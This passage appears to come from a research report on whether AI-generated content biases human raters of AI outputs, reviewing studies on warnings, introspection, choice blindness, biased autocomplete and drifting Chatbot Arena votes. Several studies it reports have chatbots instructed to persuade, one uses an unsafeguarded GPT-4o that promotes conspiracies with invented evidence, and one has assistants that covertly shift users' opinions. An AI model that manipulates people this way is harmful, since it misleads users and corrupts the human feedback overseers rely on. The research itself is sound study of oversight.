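Other studies have found that labels do matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use its advice. The findings may differ partly because asking people what they think of a message is different from measuring whether it persuades them. A rater might score an article lower for being AI-written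 and still come away with a slightly stronger belief in early scans.

### Warnings and corrections that worked better

A warning can do more when it gives people a reason for caution. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side.

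The notice cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. But the experiments covered political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't show whether the notice would protect people from false claims about health. They also didn't test whether the notice makes people resist good advice as much as bad. If it did, a rater who had read accurate articles advising against early scans would learn less from them.

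Telling readers explicitly that a claim is false can also help. Ye and colleagues describe research in which labelling repeated statements "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while tagging them "disputed" had little effect. A "disputed" tag leaves readers to decide how much to doubt the claim.

The largest reversals come from detailed corrections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then a chatbot argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Arguing against the theory was not significantly more persuasive than arguing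 for it.

The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the next experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after a chatbot argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

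These corrections came immediately after the persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show how long their effects last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) provides some evidence on this from two experiments run just after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was still lower in some analyses but not in others.

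### Why some of these work and others don't

The measures below come from different experiments on different outcomes, so only the rough order of the last column means anything.

| Measure | What people learned or did | Share of the effect it removed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Learned who wrote the message | None detected |
| Literacy notice | Learned that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them | About half |
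| Specific deepfake warning | Learned that this video was fake | About 63% in one experiment |
| Truth judgment at first exposure | Thought about whether the claim was true | About three-quarters, at least for two days |
| Point-by-point correction | Learned which claims were false and why | All of it and more |

Measures seem to help more when they bear more directly on whether a claim is true. An "AI" label gives readers almost no information about that, because AI systems write both true and false things. A warning that the confession is a deepfake removes it as evidence but leaves open whether Carter took the bribe. A point-by-point correction identifies what is wrong and often gives people something to believe instead, such as that the trails behind aircraft are ordinary condensation. That alternative fills the gap that Spearing and colleagues think leads people to keep believing the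 accusation in the deepfake.

The timing of an intervention matters less than it first appears. Ye and colleagues conclude that first exposure is the best time to intervene, and the results for truth judgments support this. But feedback at the end of the exposure phase also reduced the illusory truth effect, and the conspiracy corrections worked after people had changed their minds. The deepfake warnings, given before the video at what is supposedly the better time, still left much of its influence in place. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning that AI makes mistakes was not enough on its own to counter a misleading AI-written article, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated the article's influence.

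People also have to remember a warning or correction when they make their judgment. Most of these experiments asked for that judgment within minutes, but the rater gives a rating months after reading, and people can forget a warning or correction sooner than the claim it applies to.

The most effective measures require someone to know which claims are false, which makes them hard for overseers to apply widely. A company can correct the errors it finds in its own rating queue, but it can't correct everything its raters read elsewhere on the web. Automatic labels are easier to provide at scale, and labelling laws, which a later section covers, rely on them. But the evidence is weakest for labels that say only "AI-generated".

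Correcting false claims would also miss articles that mislead with true ones. Costello and colleagues checked the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. In their first experiment, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, about a third of its effect remained. An article could likewise accurately describe ten real patients whose early scans found something serious, without mentioning how rarely that happens.

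## Do people notice when their own judgments have been influenced?

Suppose a company asks the rater why they preferred Answer B, the one that recommends an early scan for back pain. The rater will probably have a reason, such as that B was more thorough. They may give a sincere and even true reason without mentioning the months of articles about scans. Psychologists have tested for about fifty years how often people's explanations identify what actually influenced their judgments.

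### Explaining a choice without seeing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. When asked for a cause, they look for something that would plausibly lead to such a judgment and report that. They will often be right if the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it is neither.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

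Another of their experiments is closer to the rater's situation because the influence came from something people had read earlier. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they missed the influence and explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mother used Tide.

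People can also report an influence that didn't happen. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted much the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on the same common-sense theory about what moves readers.

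Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell on whether people notice they have changed their minds. Participants wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. A rater who makes the same mistake in June would sincerely say they had always favoured early scans.

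These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them, but not how often they are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to make mistakes. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that each factor manipulated in the experiments was often only one of several causes.

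### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed each of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Another group of students rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, though by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers.

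Vanity may explain part of this, but the students didn't claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking. People can feel themselves putting off a task, but they can't feel most biases.

Pronin (2006) argues in a later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, that people judge their own bias mainly by looking inward and other people's bias by looking at behaviour. Doctors, for instance, think that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but not themselves. A rater who looks inward for a wish to promote scans will find none and may conclude that the articles had no effect.

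In one study that Pronin describes, people no longer showed this blind spot after they were taught how little introspection reveals. It was still an open question whether they would then correct their judgments. A rater could accept that they are as easily influenced as anyone else and still not know whether the articles influenced a particular rating. Asking raters about one another wouldn't solve this, because people sometimes overestimate how biased others are.

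### Defending a choice one didn't make

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested how people explain choices they hadn't made. They showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

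Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented their work in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's. They observed that nobody had built an experimental programme on the 1977 article, although it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness.

Wu adapted the method to rating AI outputs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset of preference labels and chose the better answer in each pair. On half of the trials, they then saw a single answer labeled as their choice and wrote down why they had chosen it. In four of these trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

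Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people accounted for all 18, and the other 39 reported none. Wu also classified the written reasons by which answer they described:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer they had rejected, as if they had chosen it | 42 | 21.0% |
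| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row contains the clearest cases of invented reasons. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

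The second row is harder to interpret. Wu suggests that these people had some implicit memory of their real choice. But they may have written from memory without rereading the page, and so never had a chance to notice the swap. Others may have noticed and said nothing. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. The 9% therefore includes only the swaps people reported, and they probably noticed more.

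Many participants may also have had no strong preference between the two answers, which would make a swap easier to miss. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Wu also used language models to classify the written reasons, though he checked the results by hand.

Wu's experiment shows that raters may defend a choice they didn't make. When people missed a swap, the reasons they gave were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for real choices, so a company that asks raters to justify their labels can't treat a fluent justification as proof of a considered judgment. But Wu didn't try to influence the original choices, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether earlier synthetic content had influenced them. Normal rating systems also don't swap people's answers, so missing a swap would corrupt a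 label only if something else had already changed the record. A later section covers Wu's test of how such corrupted labels affect reward models.

Defending a choice can also change what people want later. Wu cites studies in which swapped faces affected people's later choices and secretly reversed answers to a political survey shifted how people intended to vote. Writing a justification for Answer B might therefore make the rater more favourable to scans, whatever led them to choose that answer.

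### Writing with a biased assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, to test whether AI writing suggestions change people's opinions. *Science Advances* published the experiments in 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept each one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, those who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than the unaided group.

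The suggestions also moved opinions more than the list of arguments did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Writing may have contributed, since people sometimes adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, as in Bem and McConnell's experiment. The suggestions appeared while people were deciding what to say, which may have made the AI's arguments harder to set aside. The experiment with AI suggestions wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

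About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. People who disagreed with the suggestions were presumably more likely to reject them all, which would have made this group less favourable to testing from the start. The group's makeup is therefore unlikely to explain the shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who received biased suggestions shifted towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote unaided didn't change.

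Few participants recognised the AI assistant's influence. Roughly three-quarters of those who had its help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had affected their thinking or arguments.

Some of those denials could be correct, because an average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point and the rest didn't move at all. Whether participants call the suggestions balanced is also an imperfect measure of awareness, since people who have just come to agree with an argument are more likely to find it reasonable. But the experiments do show that a company relying on its users' answers would have wrongly concluded that the assistant had little or no effect.

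In the second experiment, the researchers also told some people about the AI's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

By contrast, the literacy notice that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved a chatbot's influence. People arguing with a chatbot know that they are hearing someone else's argument, and the notice gave them reasons to distrust it. People writing an essay may treat a suggestion as a possible next sentence of their own. If so, it would help to know when to show the warning, and Williams-Ceci has suggested that warnings may need to appear alongside the suggestions.

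### Why the writers felt in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works from the writer's perspective. Bhat and two of the other researchers also worked on the experiments above. The team had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that argued for or against it. Immediately after each session, they played it back and interviewed the participant about it.

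The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said that the AI hadn't influenced them "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But the writers had no control over which ideas the AI suggested. Many stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and started asking whether they agreed with the next suggestion. Rejected suggestions could also affect what they wrote, because some writers argued against them.

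The replay helped some participants see this. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but had accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After watching the replay, this person recognised that the points about fake news, mental health and harassment had all come from the assistant. Another acknowledged drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, since they could have changed the text back.

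We can't tell from nineteen interviews how common such insights are, and the replay itself may have suggested them. But the replay also gave people a record they normally lack of what they saw and what they wrote next. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that essays tended to cover the topics the AI had suggested, even after accounting for text people had accepted directly.

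For raters, the closest parallel is an interface that shows an AI-written critique while they write their own assessment. Even if they reject every sentence of the critique, it may still determine which faults they look for.

### Picking up a bias from an algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people learn an AI system's errors and repeat them in their own judgments, using experiments with 1,401 people in total.

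In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this bias and classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their initial answers became more biased too, from 49.9% "sad" before they worked with the network to 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no reliable increase.

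People picked up more of the AI system's bias when they knew its answers came from an AI than when the researchers told them, falsely, that the answers came from another person. They may have trusted the AI more because they thought machines were better at the task. An overseer who correctly recognises synthetic content could therefore still give it too much weight.

Another experiment measured what people noticed. After watching moving dots for one second, 120 people estimated what percentage moved to the right, first alone and then with three algorithms in turn. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors. Again, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

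The biased algorithm raised people's estimates by about two points compared with working alone, and the accurate one made their estimates more accurate. Glickman and Sharot found that these two changes were the same size on a common scale. But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. They rated the biased algorithm about as influential as the algorithm with random errors, which had not biased them.

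Part of this may come from how people understood the question. They also had to decide how much weight to give each algorithm in a joint answer, so they may have taken "influence" to mean how much they had chosen to rely on each one. If so, they described their deliberate trust correctly but overlooked what they had learned unintentionally. The effect was also small compared with the algorithm's 25-point error, although 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm became more biased the longer they used it.

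In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested images like those people might see while scrolling. They prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men. Participants picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then saw the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and picked again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, though nobody knows how long such effects last. The share barely changed in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

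### Objections to the evidence for unconscious influence

In a critical review from 2014, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that research on decision-making had exaggerated the role of unconscious influences. They said many studies used poor tests of awareness. A good test has to cover what drove the decision, be given soon afterwards, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. If a test fails any of these requirements, people may look unaware when they aren't.

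They applied this to the stockings. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have determined which pair came last, but shoppers would still have decided by comparing quality. Those who said that they had chosen on quality would have described their reasoning fairly well. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the same experiment, similarly distinguishes the process of deciding from the causes of that process, and contends that sceptics have blamed introspection for failing to reveal the causes.

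The objection weakens Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim about introspection, but it doesn't make the rater's report more useful for detecting influence. "B seemed more thorough" may accurately describe how the rater decided, but it doesn't show whether months of articles caused the rater to give thoroughness more weight, which the company also wants to know.

The newer AI experiments meet some of Newell and Shanks's requirements. Participants in the writing study were asked directly, and soon afterwards, whether the assistant had influenced them. But a general question about influence may not be very sensitive. In the replay interviews, some people recognised more influence once they could look at specific moments.

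### People often know what they care about

The best evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices.

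In the two experiments on homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many people used only one attribute, which made the task easy, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. For choices between films, the average was 0.57. Before seeing the results for homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44.

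Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their choices much as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights correctly. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so common sense and observation can't account for everything people know about their own decisions.

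Accuracy still varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and a self-insight questionnaire didn't identify the accurate participants. Participants also had advantages over a typical rater, because the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the screen listed every relevant attribute.

### Knowing a weight without knowing where it came from

The two sides can both be right about the rater. Suppose the rating depends on two qualities, and that Answer A is 2 points better at avoiding needless tests while Answer B is 2 points more thorough. Positive ratings favour A, as before:

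rating = 2 × (weight on avoiding needless tests) − 2 × (weight on thoroughness)

| | Weight on avoiding needless tests | Weight on thoroughness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the articles | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 |
| After the articles | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1 |

A rater as accurate as many of the people in Morris's experiments would correctly report that thoroughness mattered most. To notice the articles' influence, the rater would also need to know the first row of the table. Those experiments didn't test this, because the researchers didn't try to change anyone's weights. In Bem and McConnell's experiment, participants' opinions did change, and they remembered their old opinions as the same as their new ones.

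The articles could also change a belief rather than the weights. If the rater comes to think that early scans often catch serious problems, Answer B will seem more accurate, and the rater can truthfully say they chose it for its accuracy. Morris and colleagues supplied the facts about each home, so their results don't cover this case either.

The evidence that people report influences accurately thus concerns qualities of the options they were consciously comparing, while the evidence against mostly concerns things outside the options, such as the order of the stockings, a list of words learned earlier or an algorithm's past answers. Months of reading unlabelled synthetic content would also be an outside influence. A chatbot that the rater consulted five minutes ago should be easier to identify, since it is noticeable and a plausible cause, but most people in the writing study denied the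 assistant's influence even though it was in front of them.

Companies can therefore learn something by asking raters which qualities made them prefer an answer, especially if the interface lists the qualities and tells raters in advance to keep track of them. Companies are much less likely to get a reliable answer if they ask raters whether anything they read in the spring changed how much they value those qualities.

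## Do raters' judgments change with what they have seen?

Raters' verdicts may show what influenced them even when the raters can't report it. A company can show some raters an AI system's suggestion and compare their verdicts with those of other raters, or ask raters to judge the same item again months later. Suggestions that appear during the task change verdicts a great deal. Verdicts also change over months, but the reasons are much harder to establish.

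### AI suggestions on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when raters see an AI system's answer before giving their own. Their main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Crowdworkers tagged each quote with any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some crowdworkers worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the interface.

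The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when people had not seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and on 28% to 38% with them.

Unaided raters applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while raters who saw GPT-4's tags as plain text applied it to 19. Someone using the second group's tags would conclude that data played a much larger part in New Yorkers' decisions about vaccination.

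Naming AI as the source made little difference, which fits the weak results for "AI-generated" labels in an earlier section. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed test questions about as often as the unaided group. They also spent longer on each quote, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions.

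The task is subjective, and GPT-4's suggestions may have improved some tags by including themes that unaided raters overlooked. But when five people have seen the same suggestion, their agreement is weaker evidence that the tag is right than if they had worked independently.

The effect is particularly misleading when a company uses the raters' tags to grade the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct tags and suggests few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided raters' tags and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The same Llama 3.1 answers likewise scored 0.44 and 0.79.

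### Checking answers that are usually right

Many overseers check an AI system's answer instead of producing their own. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a value described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written all the values themselves and planted errors in some.

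People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A misleading claim about back pain is more like the last kind, since a rater can't spot it by comparing two numbers.

Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other participants did, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but a regression showed no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more inclined to accept suggestions without making them much better or worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

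A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference either. Attitude to AI did predict performance among the 1,230 participants who had reported it in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would help, because the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

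Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to measuring this by recording people's views beforehand. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants chose one and said how confident they were, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

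On average, the probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so the influence mostly improved their judgments. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's answer to every question.

People distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers. The conversation typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. But on the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong, participants ended up right only 72 times, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation.

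Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, probably because they also trusted the model less when it was right.

In a second study, participants who searched online to check GPT-4's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. If a rater looks up Answer B's claim about scans and finds more AI-written articles that repeat it, the rater could also become more confident in the claim, even if it is wrong.

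### Raters who hand the job to AI

A rater could also paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its choice. It is unknown how many raters do this, and the closest evidence is about written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among those with more than five years' experience of this work, 60% had.

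These figures count researchers who noticed at least one case, so they don't show what share of answers came from AI. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign, and the same share mentioned unusually fast answers. A preference label is only a click, so it has no writing style. Of these two signs, only speed could reveal AI use in preference labels, and a rater who consults a chatbot can easily wait before clicking.

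Raters who consult chatbots know that AI influenced their verdicts, but the company doesn't. If more raters do this each year, the pool's verdicts will move towards the chatbots' preferences, and this could be mistaken for a change in raters' own opinions even if none of them has changed their mind.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest study of changes over time uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

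Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases that a company promises not to change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

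Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. A typical model from August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across votes on all models, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024.

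Voters' ranking of the models was more stable. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That share showed no trend in 2024, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. The evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024, because the stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, when the site had few votes on few models.

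Chen and colleagues use a simple model to separate the two kinds of judgment. Write q_A and q_B for the quality a voter sees in the two answers, and r for the lowest quality the voter will accept:

vote "both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter rejects both answers if neither meets a minimum score, and otherwise picks the better one. The voter gives Answer A a 6 out of 10 and Answer B a 5. With a minimum of 4, the voter picks A. If the minimum rises to 7, the voter rejects both but still thinks A is better. Reading more critically could have the same result, because the voter would notice more flaws and score both answers lower. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether voters have raised their standards or are reading more closely.

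### Prompts, the website and the voters

Harsher verdicts could also come from harder questions, changes to the website or a different crowd of voters. To test these explanations, the researchers fitted a regression of this form:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months

Each pair has its own baseline, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. The researchers then checked whether β fell to zero when they removed other possible causes.

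| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjust for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
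| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one change and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise persisted in every test in the table. The website's code changed 56 times during the period, but the share of "both are bad" votes jumped no more at the eleven major changes than on comparison dates without one.

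The evidence on prompts is less complete because the data don't include their text. The researchers relied on difficulty tags that a language model assigned using the same criteria throughout. They calculated that unmeasured features of the prompts would need to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. But that figure depends on assumptions about how much prompts could affect votes, so harder questions may still explain part of the rise.

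Following individual voters also has limits, because the site identifies them by network address, and one "voter" could be a household or an office. Only 6% of addresses appeared over a span of at least a month, and the people using them may have been unusually interested in comparing AI systems.

However, later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each month, newcomers' first recorded vote on a given pair became 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". They had not cast any earlier votes from the same address, so they probably had higher standards before they started voting. Voters were not harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which also suggests that their standards changed gradually.

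### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

People may also rate the same thing differently without any lasting change in their standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes a study of 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two rounds, usually a few weeks apart, they rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants didn't know it would be repeated.

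Ratings of that idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that the scientists' standards moved in any particular direction.

The evidence that individual scientists were inconsistent is stronger. The agreement between their two ratings was 0.59 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). Zhang and colleagues estimated the typical error in a single rating at 1.585 points. A change between two ratings contains the error from both, so the smallest change that clearly stands out from noise is:

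1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A scientist who rated the idea 5 in the first round would have to rate it above 9.4 or below 0.6 in the second for us to be confident that their opinion had changed. Averages over many people are much more precise, which is why the Arena study could detect a rise of less than two points a month.

The researchers estimated how much weight the scientists gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities when judging an idea overall, and found similar weights in both rounds.

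### What else could have changed the raters

Neither study isolates synthetic content as the cause. The Arena data don't include what voters read or which other AI systems they used. Voters may instead have learned what better AI can do. Someone who has used a newer model may notice that an older model's advice on back pain leaves out the warning signs that mean a person should see a doctor, and reject an answer they would once have accepted.

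That would still be an influence of synthetic content, since the newer model's answers would have taught the voter what to expect. But it would probably improve the voter's judgment, unlike a mistaken belief in early scans picked up from unlabelled articles. A company might want its ratings to reflect the higher expectations of AI but not the mistaken medical belief.

During the same months, people also got more practice with chatbots and may have heard more about the chatbots' mistakes. The average quality of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so Chen and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily.

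The scientists saw AI-generated ideas between their two ratings of the repeated idea, and this may have changed how the repeated idea looked by comparison. But because every participant saw AI-generated ideas, there is no way to tell what difference they made.

Arena's stable ranking is also less reassuring than it looks for companies that train on preference labels. It shows that, on average across all topics, voters kept choosing the stronger models about as often as before. Their preferences on particular topics could still have changed a good deal. For example, if voters had come to prefer answers that recommend early scans, the average would change only if strong and weak models differed in how often they recommend scans and enough of the votes were about medical questions.

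### Preferences that seemed to last two years

Some evidence suggests that people's preferences about AI are fairly stable. In 2023, participants in the PRISM project wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

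The researchers showed the participants their old statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. Despite two years of growing AI use, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed. When the researchers sorted the preferences in the statements into groups, only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

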